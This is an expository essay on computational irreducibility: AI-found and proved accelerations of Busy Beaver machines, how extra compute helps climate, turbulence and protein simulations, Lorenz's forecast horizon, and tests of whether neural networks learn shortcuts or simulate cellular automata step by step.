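Choosing the starting tape helps because some cases may never occur in an ordinary run. For Antihydra, the first Python function had no halting rule because the first number never ran out in the data. Given a first number of 0 and an odd second number, the function predicted −1 ones. Running the machine from such a tape showed that it halts in that case, which supplied the missing rule.

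The final proof must establish each rule and also show that the rules are closed, meaning that every configuration they lead to either halts or fits another rule. Otherwise an accelerated run might reach a tape to which no rule applies.

The system started with 1,094 six-state holdouts and 69 from two other sizes of machine. For 52 machines, 50 of them six-state, at least two conjectures fitted the data perfectly. The researchers allowed more attempts on these 52, and eventually proved accelerations for 26 machines. Eleven were six-state machines with no published rules, and people had already studied the other 15.

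One of the new results describes a machine's tape with three numbers, (a, b, c), which give the lengths of three blocks of 1s. While b and c are both positive, each move adds 6 to a and subtracts 1 from b and c. Once b has run out, the next triple depends on whether a is odd or even. The run begins

(5, 2, 0) → (8, 0, 1) → (5, 2, 5) → (11, 1, 4) → (17, 0, 3) → (5, 11, 1),

and the machine halts if b and c are ever 0 together. As with Antihydra, the rules replace a question about a tape with a question about arithmetic but don't answer it.

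Dos Santos and colleagues provisionally call the eleven machines Cryptids, a word they use for any holdout that has an exact, compact description but an unresolved halting question. The Busy Beaver community also requires the underlying mathematical problem to be thought genuinely hard, and it is not yet known whether the new machines meet that condition. Some of the 52 candidates have already turned out to be solvable. The proofs are more secure than the classification because they have been checked in Lean, although Dos Santos and colleagues mark several of the 15 earlier machines as not checked by hand.

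### How far the rules match human ones

For the 15 machines that people had already studied, Dos Santos and colleagues compared the system's rules with the human ones. Three of the 15 are really the same machine started in different states, so the last column counts them once:

| Relation to the human rules | Machines | Counting equivalent machines once |
|---|---|---|
| Same configurations and same moves, apart from notation | 2 | 2 |
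| Same behaviour, but different configurations or a different size of move | 8 | 6 |
| A different system of rules | 3 | 3 |
| Not determined | 2 | 2 |

Any two correct sets of rules for the same machine must agree about what it does, but they can differ in which configurations they use as landmarks and how far each rule jumps between them. Ten of the 15 agree with the human rules at first sight, but the system chose the same landmarks and jumps as people in only two cases.

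In most of the eight reformulated cases, the system's moves were smaller than the human ones, so several of its rules make up one human rule. In the triples above, for example, a person might go straight from (5, 2, 5) to (17, 0, 3) by subtracting 2 from b and c at once, and both versions would be correct. Antihydra can similarly be described by single round trips, by the rules for A(a, b), or by Kuperberg's larger jumps. This difference is fairly minor, since anyone who has the small moves can usually combine them.

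The three different systems diverge more from the human versions, but they don't show that Gemini prefers concepts unfamiliar to people. For some of these machines, the human rules were incomplete or depended on an unproved inequality, so there was no finished human version to match.

Several features of the search made agreement more likely, starting with how the pattern detector chooses blocks. It gives each possible block a simplicity score, the number of repetitions divided by the block's length. It therefore reads 01010101 as four copies of 01, which scores 4/2 = 2, rather than two copies of 0101, which scores 2/4 = 0.5. It also considers no block longer than eight symbols. These choices are sensible, but people make the same ones when they write a tape as 1ᵃ01ᵇ, so Gemini received its data in a notation much like the one people had used to find their rules.

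This notation misses some kinds of order. Suppose part of a tape works as a binary counter. Its digits form a different arrangement of blocks at almost every count, so most of its configurations would fall into different patterns and few would reach the top 100. A rule based on the number the digits represent might be short and exact, but the detector would probably not help Gemini find it.

The search also targeted Collatz-like rules, in which the next numbers come from simple arithmetic that depends on remainders, such as whether a number is odd or even. Dos Santos and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. The search found no candidate for the other 1,044 six-state machines, but they may still have compact rules, either of another kind or Collatz-like ones that the system missed in 5 million steps.

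A second stage produced seven of the eleven new accelerations and eleven of the 15 for machines already studied. It used a newer model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, which had access to the earlier results and code. The model could choose which of the remaining candidates to work on, and it earned more points for more compressed rules. Its instructions set a target of fewer than 15 rules per machine and pointed to a finished proof as an example to follow. The 26 successes therefore come from a search for short, familiar-looking rules and can't be treated as a sample of what an unrestricted system would find.

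Gemini's training data may also have included some of the human rules, because people had posted many of them on a public wiki. The new machines had no published rules, which avoids this problem but also leaves no human rules for comparison.

We have some reason to expect agreement even without these biases. An exact rule can skip many steps only if something about the process repeats, and long blocks of identical symbols are the easiest repetition for a six-state machine to create and use. People and programs may both describe tapes in blocks because the machines really work that way. The two exact matches are consistent with this explanation, but the shared notation would explain them equally well.

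The study is therefore good evidence that a language model can find and prove exact accelerations, but only weak evidence about whether a system free to choose its own descriptions would arrive at human concepts. A better test would vary the notation by giving Gemini the raw tapes, or a detector that scores blocks differently, and reward it only for how many steps its rules skip. People who hadn't seen its rules could also analyse the eleven new machines. If they and Gemini still chose the same landmarks, the simplicity score could no longer explain the agreement.

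## Working out what extra compute buys in a simulation

If nobody has found a shortcut, a coarse law or an acceleration for a process, the only option left is to run it. Whether a bigger computer helps depends on which resource the simulation uses up first. A useful estimate has four entries:

1. Total work: how many elementary updates the run takes, such as updates of one cell in rule 30 or one grid point in a fluid.
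2. Serial steps: how many steps must come one after another, however many processors there are.
3. Memory: how much data the machine must hold at once.
4. Accuracy of the starting state: how precisely the forecaster must know the start to get the answer right.

Extra processors can share the work, and they usually come with more memory. They don't reduce the number of serial steps, and no computer can make up for missing measurements.

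For rule 30 started from one black cell, the total work grows as t², where t is the number of steps, so ten times as much work allows only √10, or about 3.2, times as many steps. Two million processors could update the whole row at once, but a run of a million steps would still take a million rounds. Neither memory nor the starting state limits the run. The program only has to keep the current row, which fits in 250 kilobytes, and the starting state is one black cell by definition.

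The fourth entry matters if the starting row comes from measurements. Under rule 30, a change in one cell always spreads to the right by one place per step. A forecaster who has a single starting cell wrong will therefore get the wrong colour for the cell t places to its right after t steps.

### Finer grids and turbulence

A fluid simulation divides space into grid cells and time into steps. Halving the grid spacing in all three dimensions produces eight times as many cells. The time step usually has to be halved as well, because the calculation becomes unstable if the fluid crosses much more than one cell per step. The finer simulation therefore takes 16 times the total work, eight times the memory and twice as many serial steps. At that rate, ten times the work makes the grid only 1.8 times finer.

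Turbulent flows need very fine grids because their large eddies break up into ever smaller ones, until viscosity smooths out the smallest. The range of eddy sizes depends on the Reynolds number, Re, which is the flow's speed times its size divided by the fluid's viscosity. *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence* (Valadão, Aurell and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard estimate that the smallest eddies are Re^(3/4) times smaller than the largest. A direct simulation, which computes every eddy, therefore needs about Re^(3/4) grid points in each direction, or Re^(9/4) in all. It also needs about Re^(3/4) time steps for the fluid to cross the region once. The total work therefore grows as Re³, so ten times the work raises the Reynolds number that can be simulated by a factor of only 2.2.

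*Grid-point and time-step requirements for direct numerical simulation and large-eddy simulation* (Yang and Griffin, 2020) gives a slightly lower exponent of 2.91 for air flowing along a surface. The paper's grid widens away from the surface, where the smallest eddies are larger. The table below applies the paper's formulas to a simplified airliner wing with a Reynolds number of 30 million. The last column is for a simulation that computes only the larger eddies and uses formulas for the smaller ones and for the air next to the wing.

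| | Direct simulation | With formulas |
|---|---|---|
| Grid points | 1.4 × 10¹¹ | 8 × 10⁷ |
| Time steps for the air to cross the wing once | 480,000 | 2,000 |
| Total work (point updates) | 6.5 × 10¹⁶ | 1.6 × 10¹¹ |

The formulas reduce the work by a factor of about 400,000. If computing power doubled every two years, hardware would take about 37 years to make up the difference. Much of the gap comes from the serial steps, and Yang and Griffin note that simulated time is very difficult to split among processors.

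Simulating the atmosphere directly would take far more computation. For a wind of 10 metres per second and a length of one kilometre, Valadão and colleagues put the Reynolds number at about 10⁹, which makes the smallest eddies about 0.2 millimetres across. Simulating one cubic kilometre of air at that scale, for the 100 seconds the wind takes to cross it, would require about 1.8 × 10²⁰ grid points and 5.6 million time steps, or about 10²⁷ updates. If each update took 1,000 operations, a computer performing 10¹⁸ operations a second would need about 32,000 years. Every weather and climate model therefore uses formulas for small eddies. But modellers can choose which other processes to compute directly, and more compute has allowed them to include thunderstorms.

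### Computing storms instead of estimating them

In the tropics, thunderstorms carry much of the heat and moisture upwards (deep convection). Their rising columns of air are typically a few kilometres wide. According to Russo (2025), global models have had a grid spacing of about 50 km, so a whole storm fits inside one cell. These models use a formula to estimate how much heat and water a cell's storms carry upwards, based on the cell's average temperature and humidity. The formula is approximate because two cells with the same averages can contain different storms.

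A model with a grid spacing of about 1 km can do without this formula because it computes the rising air from the same equations of motion as the wind. Going from 50 km to 1.25 km makes the horizontal grid 40 times finer. If the number of layers stays the same, there are 40² times as many cells and 40 times as many time steps, so the work increases by a factor of 64,000.

Klocke, Frauen and colleagues (2025), in *Computing the Full Earth System at 1 km Resolution*, describe global runs of this kind with ICON, a weather and climate model that German and Swiss institutes develop together. Their version has a grid spacing of 1.25 km and includes the ocean, the land, vegetation and the carbon cycle. Its atmosphere consists of 336 million columns, each with 90 cells, and advances 10 seconds per step. The state of the whole model comes to nearly 10¹² numbers, which take up 8 tebibytes. The team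 ran it on JUPITER, a supercomputer in Jülich, Germany, using different numbers of Nvidia's GH200 chips:

| Chips | Simulated days per day | Simulated days per day for every 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 32.7 | 16.0 |
| 4,096 | 59.5 | 14.5 |
| 20,480 | 145.7 | 7.1 |

The model needed at least 2,048 chips to fit in memory. Ten times as many chips made it only 4.5 times faster. Each simulated day takes 8,640 atmospheric steps, run one after another, and at top speed the machine completes one every 69 milliseconds. With more chips, each handles fewer cells and has too little work in a step to keep it busy.

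The same 20,480 chips could instead run five simulations at once, on 4,096 chips each. Together they would cover about 298 simulated days per real day, twice as many as the single large run, although each would advance less than half as fast. For this model, extra compute therefore produces more simulated time when it is used for additional runs than when it is used to speed up one.

At the top speed, the model could simulate a decade in about a month, according to DKRZ's *Hamburg climate scientists receive international award for groundbreaking achievements* (2025). But the speeds were measured in test runs of only three simulated hours, which take 74 seconds at the top speed. The timings exclude start-up, and the model wrote no output during the runs. Klocke and colleagues planned a production run of 13 months.

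SCREAM, an American atmosphere model, reached 458 simulated days per day on 32,768 graphics chips at a grid spacing of 3.25 km. Klocke and colleagues use the cube rule to compare this with a model at 1.25 km. The 1.25 km grid is 2.6 times finer and takes 2.6³, or about 17.6, times the work, so SCREAM would run at about 26 simulated days per day on the same machine.

Destination Earth, a European Commission programme, used a coarser grid to allow longer runs. LUMI's *ClimateDT shortlisted for the ACM Gordon Bell* lists its three models as ICON, IFS-NEMO and IFS-FESOM. Quantum Zeitgeist's *ECMWF Team Submits Kilometre-Scale Climate Model for Gordon Bell Prize* reports that the models produced projections to 2040 on a grid of about 5 km, at roughly 0.6 simulated years per day. By the cube rule, a 5 km grid takes 1/64 of the work of a 1.25 km grid.

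### What improved and which formulas remain

Three simulated hours are too few to show whether the climate comes out more accurately, but Klocke and colleagues can claim that their model represents chains of events that the convection formula left out. For example, sunshine heats the land and sets off afternoon thunderstorms, and the rain then affects how much carbon the plants take up. Longer runs on coarser grids have already produced results of this kind. Yoon and Hohenegger found that Amazon rainfall responded only weakly to deforestation in a global model that computes storms directly. Nielsen and colleagues found that tropical cyclones in a 5 km version of ICON triggered plankton blooms and caused the ocean to take up carbon dioxide.

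Removing the convection formula also makes the model simpler. The many formulas in a coarse model are hard to separate and test one at a time.

Several other formulas remain at this scale. A single ICON cell full of cloud may contain more than 10¹⁶ droplets, but models of this kind keep only a few totals, such as the mass of cloud water and of rain, and use formulas for how droplets form, merge and fall. They also use formulas for eddies smaller than a cell. To calculate radiation, they group wavelengths into bands and usually treat each column of air separately. ICON also sorts the world's vegetation into at most eleven plant types.

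Even the convection is only partly resolved. A simulation needs several cells across a feature to represent it well, so a 1.25 km grid captures large thunderstorms better than small cumulus clouds. According to Klocke and colleagues, a Japanese team has run NICAM, another global atmosphere model, on a 0.22 km grid. The team reported that clouds, rain and convection differed from those in its kilometre-scale runs, so the results still depend on the grid.

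The need to run time steps one after another would eventually limit the use of finer grids. A grid spacing of 100 metres would require ICON's time step to be 12.5 times shorter. Even if extra chips kept the computing time per step at 69 milliseconds, the model would simulate fewer than 12 days per day of computing, and a thirty-year run would take more than two and a half years.

Coarse models are also still better for studies that span centuries. Klocke and colleagues say such studies become practical at about 3,000 simulated days per day of computing, or a century in 12 days. The 1.25 km model would need 250 days. More compute has therefore made the convection formula unnecessary for some questions about years and decades, but the formula is still useful for longer periods.

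### Simulating proteins atom by atom

Serial steps limit molecular dynamics even more. These simulations track individual atoms, such as those of a protein in water. At each step, the program calculates the force on every atom, then moves them all slightly. The fastest vibrations involve hydrogen atoms and take about 10 femtoseconds (a femtosecond is 10⁻¹⁵ seconds), so a step is usually only 1 to 2.5 femtoseconds long. Many proteins take microseconds to seconds to fold or change shape.

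At 2.5 femtoseconds per step, simulating one millisecond takes 4 × 10¹¹ steps. To finish within 100 days, a machine must complete about 46,000 steps a second, or one every 22 microseconds. A small protein and the water around it may have only 20,000 atoms, so adding processors soon stops helping. The main difficulty is passing data between processors quickly enough.

D. E. Shaw Research, a company in New York, built a special-purpose machine called Anton to solve this problem. Its chips have circuits designed to calculate the forces between atoms and exchange the results quickly. In 2010 the company reported a simulation that covered slightly more than a millisecond of a small protein's motion. By 2021 its third-generation machine could simulate about 20 microseconds in a morning. These machines get through the steps faster, but like the people who solved the LCS35 puzzle, they have to do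 every one. At a millisecond every 100 days, a process lasting one second would still take about 270 years to simulate.

Molecular dynamics is already an abstraction, because it replaces the electrons with formulas for the forces between atoms. Simulating the electrons as well would take far more computation per step, and each step would cover no more simulated time.

The four entries for these examples are very different:

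| Simulation | Total work | Serial steps | Memory | Starting state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 30, a million steps from one black cell | 10¹² cell updates | 10⁶ | 250 kilobytes | Exact by definition |
| A cubic kilometre of air, every eddy, 100 seconds | 10²⁷ point updates | 5.6 × 10⁶ | 6 × 10²¹ bytes | Impossible to measure fully |
| ICON's atmosphere at 1.25 km, one year | 10¹⁷ cell updates | 3.2 × 10⁶ | 8 tebibytes for the whole model | Approximate |
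| A small protein in water, one millisecond | 10¹⁶ atom updates | 4 × 10¹¹ | A few megabytes | Approximate |

The year of climate takes about ten times as many updates as the protein, but the protein takes more than 100,000 times as many serial steps. A larger supercomputer helps with the climate simulation but hardly at all with the protein. Updates differ in how much computation they take, so the first column gives only a rough comparison.

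### What a better starting state buys

In weather forecasting, the accuracy of the starting state becomes the limit. If two runs of a model begin from almost identical states, the difference between them at first grows exponentially. Suppose that it doubles every d days, that the starting error is δ and that the largest tolerable error is Δ. The forecast then lasts

d × log₂(Δ/δ) days.

For example, suppose errors double every two days and a forecast becomes useless once its error has grown 32-fold, which takes five doublings, or ten days. A starting state ten times as accurate adds 3.3 doublings, or 6.6 days, and one a hundred times as accurate adds 13.3 days. Once the model's own errors are small, more compute can extend the forecast only by helping forecasters estimate the starting state more accurately from their observations.

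Estimates of the doubling time have fallen over the years. *Horizontal resolution impact short and long range forecast error* lists 5 days from Charney and colleagues in 1966, 3 days from Smagorinsky in 1969 and 1.85 days from Edward Lorenz in 1982. On these figures, a tenfold better starting state extends the forecast by about 17, 10 and 6 days respectively. The early models left out small-scale motions, and *The Forecast Skill Horizon* points out that errors grow faster at smaller scales. We therefore can't assume that a coarse model's doubling time still holds when the starting error is tiny.

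### Lorenz's argument for a fixed horizon

Lorenz (1969), in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*, proposed that in some fluids better data cannot extend the forecast indefinitely. Two almost identical states would become as different as two randomly chosen ones within a finite time, which "cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error". The formula above, by contrast, implies that better data always extend the forecast, even if only slowly.

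Valadão and colleagues give a short version of the argument, due to Douglas Lilly:

1. An error in eddies of one size spreads to eddies twice as large in about the time that the smaller eddies take to turn over.
2. In ordinary three-dimensional turbulence, eddies half as large turn over in 2^(−2/3), or 0.63, of the time.
3. If the largest eddies turn over in time T, an error that begins in very small eddies therefore affects the largest ones after about T × (1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + 0.25 + …).

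The terms shrink so quickly that the sum never exceeds 2.7 T, however small the first eddies are. If T is four days and the only errors are in eddies 1,024 times smaller than the largest, the forecast lasts 10.7 days. Extending perfect observations to every smaller scale would add at most 1.6 hours.

Lorenz estimated prediction horizons of about an hour for cumulus clouds, a few days for ordinary weather systems and a few weeks for the largest patterns. *The real butterfly effect* argues that he used the phrase "butterfly effect" to mean this absolute limit, rather than the sensitivity to starting conditions it now suggests. His 1963 model could not have shown such a limit because, as Physics Today's *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* explains, its equations do not describe how different scales interact.

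In real air the sum has a last term, since viscosity smooths out anything smaller than the smallest eddies. Below that size, errors grow exponentially again, and better data could in principle extend the forecast further. But the errors grow so fast that, by the formula Valadão and colleagues derive, each additional period T at a Reynolds number of 10⁹ would require a starting error about 10^13,700 times smaller. The random thermal motion of the air's molecules causes far larger disturbances than that, so the limit is fixed in practice, even if the exact equations allow a longer forecast.

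The argument depends on small eddies turning over faster than large ones, and whether they do depends on how the flow's energy is divided among the scales. *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* considers two cases. If the energy falls off as the −5/3 power of the wavenumber (which is higher for smaller eddies), predictability is limited, as in the sum above. If it falls off as the −3 power, eddies of every size turn over in about the same time, so each term in the sum is about T and the total grows without limit as the error begins in smaller and smaller eddies.

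The atmosphere is close to the −3 case for weather systems thousands of kilometres across and closer to the −5/3 case below a few hundred kilometres. Leung, Leutbecher and colleagues also question the basis for the barrier, because Lorenz based his 1969 model on two-dimensional turbulence. The case for a fixed horizon is therefore strongest for small-scale weather. The horizon affects larger weather systems only through errors that spread up from smaller scales.

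Durran and Gingrich (2014) found that errors in the large scales, rather than in small eddies, may often be the main limit on regional forecasts. In such cases, better measurements of the large-scale flow would still help.

*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) challenges the usual limit of two weeks more directly. Vonich and Hakim used GraphCast, a trained network that forecasts weather, and adjusted its starting states until the forecasts matched what had happened in 2020. The error at ten days fell by 86% on average. In longer tests, the forecasts retained some skill for 33 days, and by a common standard they remained useful for 27.5 days.

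These starting states could be found only in hindsight, because finding them required data on the weather they were supposed to predict. When Vonich and Hakim put the same states into a different network, the error fell by no more than 21%, so much of the original improvement probably came from compensating for GraphCast's faults. GraphCast's grid also had a spacing of about 100 km, which leaves out the small motions that Lorenz's argument relies on. The experiment shows that some starting states lead this model to follow the real weather for a month, but not that anybody could identify one in advance.

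Other studies that Vonich and Hakim review put the horizon only slightly beyond two weeks. Zhang and colleagues found that cutting today's starting errors tenfold would extend forecasts for the middle latitudes to about 15 days. In Judt's experiments with models that compute convection, errors levelled off after about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics. Two weeks is a good working figure for daily weather outside the tropics, but not a fixed limit.

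### Telling chaos from irreducibility

A process can be hard to predict because information is missing, as with the weather, or because it is computationally irreducible, and either can happen without the other. Under rule 90, a cell's colour after 1,024 steps is the sum, modulo 2, of the starting cells 1,024 places to its left and right. This formula gives the answer immediately, but the answer is wrong if the forecaster has one of those two cells wrong. For rule 30 started from one black cell, the starting state is known exactly, but nobody knows a shortcut. A faster computer would therefore help with rule 30, while predicting rule 90 better would require more accurate measurements of the starting cells.

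For a real process, one can test whether the measurements are precise enough by running the simulation twice, from starting states that differ by about the measurement error. If the two answers disagree at the time of interest, more compute will not produce a reliable answer from those measurements. If they agree, any remaining error probably comes from the model or the grid, and a finer simulation may reduce it. However, the two runs may agree for longer than they should if the simulation leaves out the small scales.

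The result of this test depends on the question. Two runs of ICON that begin with slightly different winds will produce different weather for a particular day next year, but may produce nearly the same average rainfall over thirty years. Climate modellers can simulate decades, even though weather forecasts fail after about two weeks, because long-term averages depend much less on the exact starting state. In practice they are limited by total work, memory and, above all, the millions of steps that must run one after another.

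## Testing whether a trained network has found a shortcut

A trained network can sometimes predict in seconds what a simulation would take days to compute. Such a network is an emulator. It learns from examples of a simulation's output, or from real measurements, and then predicts new cases without running the simulation. Training may have found a shortcut that nobody knew about. But the network may instead have learned which answers are usual, or it may be carrying out the simulation's steps internally. Four checks help to tell which:

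1. Count the network's operations and the simulation's, and compare how both grow with the horizon, the number of steps ahead.
2. Ask for horizons longer than any in the training data.
3. Change the starting states, especially to rare ones.
4. Look inside the network for the states that the simulation would pass through.

| Check | Real shortcut | Good guess on common cases | Hidden simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
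| Cost | Grows much more slowly than the simulation's | Stays low | Grows with the number of steps |
| Longer horizons | Still accurate | Accuracy falls | Accurate only if the network can carry out more steps |
| Rare starting states | Still accurate | Accuracy falls | Still accurate |
| Inside the network | No chain of intermediate states | No chain of intermediate states | Intermediate states in order |

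Rule 102 has a shortcut that would pass all four tests. Under this rule, each cell becomes the sum, modulo 2, of itself and its right neighbour. After two steps, the right neighbour appears twice in the sum and cancels, leaving the cell plus the one two places to its right. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) repeats this doubling to show that after 2ⁿ steps a cell is the sum of only two starting cells, itself and the one 2ⁿ places to its right. Finding a cell's value after 1,024 steps therefore takes one addition instead of 524,800 cell updates.

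If a network had learned this shortcut from runs of up to 64 steps, it would still be right at 1,024 steps, and changing any of the 1,023 cells between the two that matter would not affect its answer. It should also be right when the number of steps is not a power of two. After 1,000 steps, for example, a cell is the sum of 64 starting cells, because 1,000 has six 1s in binary, so a network that had learned only the two-cell pattern would fail.

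### Networks trained on cellular automata

In *Can AI Solve Science?*, Wolfram trained a network to continue the pattern of a cellular automaton that mixes simple and complicated behaviour. The network had 59 layers, or stages of calculation, and about 800,000 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It learned to predict the bottom half of a pattern from the top half, using 32 million examples, each 64 cells wide. Its predictions were basically right where the pattern was simple, but often only "vaguely right" where it was complicated. Once a prediction went slightly wrong, the rest got worse.

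The network seems to be guessing well on common cases, and it also fails the check that it uses less computation than the rule. Running the rule for another 64 steps takes 4,096 look-ups in a small table. The network uses each of its 800,000 parameters at least once, so it does roughly 200 times as many operations and gets a worse answer.

Wolfram attributes the failure to computational irreducibility. He may be right, but the experiment can't show it, because networks often fail to learn even an automaton's rule.

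In *It's Hard For Neural Networks to Learn the Game of Life*, Springer and Kenyon (2020) tested whether training would find a solution they already knew existed. By choosing the weights by hand, they built a convolutional network, which applies the same calculation around every cell, that ran n steps of Life without error. It used 2n + 1 layers and 23n + 2 weights, or 25 weights for one step. They then trained 64 networks of the same shape from random starting weights, each on a million boards. For one step, three out of 64 learned the rule. For two to five steps, none did.

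Wider networks did better. More than half succeeded at one step with three times the minimal width, and at two steps with four times. For three or more steps, no more than half succeeded even at 24 times the minimal width, the most that Springer and Kenyon tried. These networks could only have learned to simulate, because each pair of layers carries influence one cell outwards, as one step of Life does. The failures therefore came from training, which rarely found weights that were known to exist.

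Later work has made it easier to train networks to predict one step of the Game of Life, but has helped less with several steps. *Data-Centric Approach to Constrained Machine Learning* (2024) also reports failed attempts to train minimal networks to predict three or more steps ahead. *It's Much Easier for Neural Networks to learn Game of Life Dynamics* (2026) reports easier learning with polynomial activation functions, which a network applies to its weighted sums, but only for a single step. The rule is awkward for ordinary networks to learn because a cell's chance of being alive rises and then falls as the number of live neighbours grows.

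*Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?* (Guo and Liu, 2026) tests several standard kinds of network on a family of 262,144 cellular automaton rules, run on an 8 × 8 grid whose edges wrap around. In the main test, the network receives eight frames produced by a rule that was not in its training data and has to generate the next eight. The run succeeds only if all 512 cells in those frames are right.

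A convolutional network got 96.3% of the cells right but got every cell right in only 18.9% of the runs. If errors were independent, even a network with 99.9% accuracy per cell would make at least one error in about 40% of 512-cell runs, because 0.999⁵¹² ≈ 0.60. High accuracy per cell is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned the rule, let alone a shortcut.

Small changes repaired most of the failures. A transformer, the kind of network behind language models, completed 25.8% of runs at first and 99.9% after Guo and Liu added each cell's neighbourhood in the previous frame to that cell's data. Each cell's data then held both a situation and its outcome, so the network could look up what had followed the same situation before. A different version with only 2,600 parameters completed every run.

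Another repair, more relevant to shortcuts, involves a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in stages. The model completed 42.2% of the runs when it generated all eight frames of Life together. When Guo and Liu kept the same weights but made it finish each frame before starting the next, it completed 99.9%. The model was much better at applying the rule to a finished frame than at producing later frames before the earlier ones were finished.

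The repaired networks are accurate because they simulate. The same is true of the network in *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (2026). It learned to predict the next row of rule 110 from rows of 32 cells and stayed exact at every length tested. Computing row 1,000 with it requires applying it 1,000 times.

### How layers limit serial steps

To skip steps, a network has to predict a distant row without generating the rows in between. A transformer processes all the cells in parallel, but its layers run one after another, so the number of layers limits how many serial steps it can perform in a single pass.

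*Learning Elementary Cellular Automata with Transformers* (Burtsev, 2024) measured this limit. The transformers received ten successive rows of 20 cells and had to predict a later row. Each cell's next value depended on five cells, which allows about 4.3 billion rules, and the test used only rules absent from the training data. The network needed two layers to predict the next row accurately, four to predict two rows ahead, seven for three and ten for four.

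A network that was internally simulating the system would need a few more layers for every extra step. At three layers per step, predicting 1,000 steps ahead would take about 3,000 layers. Even when Burtsev also supplied the rule, a four-layer network got only about 75% of the cells right three or four steps ahead, so working out the rule was not the main obstacle.

*Beyond Memorization* (2025) used the same kind of data but counted a prediction as correct only if the whole row was right. Four-layer transformers were correct 95% of the time for the next row, 40% for the row two steps ahead and less than 25% for the row three steps ahead. Adding layers helped a great deal up to six layers but not beyond that, and making the layers wider hardly helped.

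In principle, a wide network could replace a deep one by storing the combined effect of several steps in one table. For a fixed rule of this kind, a cell's value after t steps depends on 4t + 1 starting cells, so the table needs 2^(4t+1) entries: 32 for one step, 131,072 for four and about two trillion for ten. The table soon becomes too large to store, let alone to learn from examples.

A growing need for layers is only indirect evidence of a hidden simulation. In *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, Gray (2026) examined two-layer transformers trained on rule 150, which sets each cell to the sum, modulo 2, of itself and its two neighbours. Gray used probes, small models trained to read one quantity from a network's internal values. After the first layer, probes could partly recover the neighbours' values, but not the sum. After the second, they recovered the sum with 98.4%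 accuracy. The first layer apparently gathers the values and the second adds them.

Rule 150 has a formula for many steps, as rule 90 does, but these networks could do without it because they were trained to predict one step at a time, with each prediction becoming the next input. To test for a hidden simulation, one could instead train a network to predict row 8 directly from row 0 and probe its layers for rows 1 to 7. If they appear in order, the next test is to alter the internal copy of row 4 and see whether the output changes as the rule implies. This second test is needed because a probe can pick up information that the network never uses.

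### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical account of the limit on layers. A transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can solve only problems in TC⁰, a class of problems solvable by circuits of constant depth and polynomial size. TC⁰ lies inside NC, the class of problems that many processors working in parallel can solve quickly. Neary and Woods proved that predicting rule 110 is P-complete. So unless P = NC, no such transformer of polynomial width can predict t steps of rule 110 in a single pass for every starting row and every t.

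The hypothesis itself is the stronger claim that progress on many important problems, such as physical simulation, sequential decisions and mathematical reasoning, requires more serial computation, not just more parallel computation.

Liu and colleagues call transformers "provably incapable" of solving such problems in general. This is too strong because the proof relies on the unproved assumption that P and NC differ. They also write that rule 110 has to be simulated one step at a time, which P-completeness doesn't imply. They acknowledge that their argument covers only the hardest cases and exact answers, so a parallel method may still handle most cases that come up in practice or give good approximations. For predicting a row of 20 cells four steps ahead, Burtsev's measurements are more informative than a theorem about how the required computation grows with problem size.

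One way around the limit is to run the same layers several times. Lee, McLeish and colleagues (2026) tried this on rule 110 in *Do Language Models Need Sleep?* A four-layer network read four separate rows of 24 cells, losing access to each row before it moved on. It then had to predict the first cell of each row after 32 steps of the rule. Random guessing would get all four cells right about 6% of the time. With one pass over each row, the network got all four right about 10% of the time. With the same training data, two passes raised this to about 20%, and three or four passes to more than 30%.

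The extra serial computation clearly helped. But three passes through four layers is only 12 layers for 32 steps, so the network must have either computed several steps in one layer or learned to guess well on some rows. We can't tell which from the scores alone.

### Language models that write out the steps

Chain of thought, in which a language model writes out its intermediate results before answering, adds far more serial steps. The model runs a complete pass for each token, or small piece of text, that it writes, and each pass can use all the earlier tokens. A four-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens can therefore perform up to 4,000 layers of calculation in sequence. In *Beyond Memorization*, four-layer models mostly failed at two steps ahead without writing out the intermediate rows, but were almost perfect up to four steps ahead when they learned to write them. The improvement comes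 from simulation, since the model writes each row before computing the next.

A long simulation also requires a very low error rate at each step. If each step is right with probability p and the model never corrects an error, it has an even chance of completing ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps without a mistake. That is 69 steps at 99% accuracy, 693 at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, derive this formula and measure how far real models get on a deliberately easy task. The model receives a list of words with a number for each. It then has to look up one word after another and keep a running total. These are the numbers of steps that models could carry out in a single reply:

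| Model | Steps |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, without chain of thought | Fails at 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing | More than 100 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | More than 2,100 |

Models that answered without reasoning also became less accurate as they went on. When Sinha and colleagues planted errors in the record of earlier answers, the models made more errors of their own, and larger models were no less affected. Models that reasoned in writing did not have this problem.

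These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may go considerably further. The task also measures how reliably a model carries out steps, not whether the steps are necessary. For example, a list doesn't have to be added up one number at a time, because there is a fast parallel method.

*ExeWorldBench* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, two of the leading models of autumn 2026, on writing code for three-dimensional scenes in which one mechanical event sets off the next. Scores fell as the number of stages grew. At 13 stages, GPT-6 Astra scored roughly a fifth of what it had scored on short sequences, and so did Fable 5.1 when it worked through Anthropic's coding tool. GPT-6 Astra's score fell much less when it worked through OpenAI's coding tool. Each stage involves much more than adding a number, so 13 stages and 2,100 additions are not comparable.

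*Beyond Memorization* also tested language models on cellular automata presented as a word problem. Friends around a table raise or lower their hands according to a hidden rule about their neighbours, and the model has to predict a later round. With seven friends, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right about 72% of the time one round ahead and 69% four rounds ahead. Because its accuracy fell so little over the extra rounds, most of its errors probably came from working out the rule, or from the automatic extraction of its answers, which was only about 80% accurate. On a harder version with 20 friends and rules involving five people, no model exceeded 10% accuracy.

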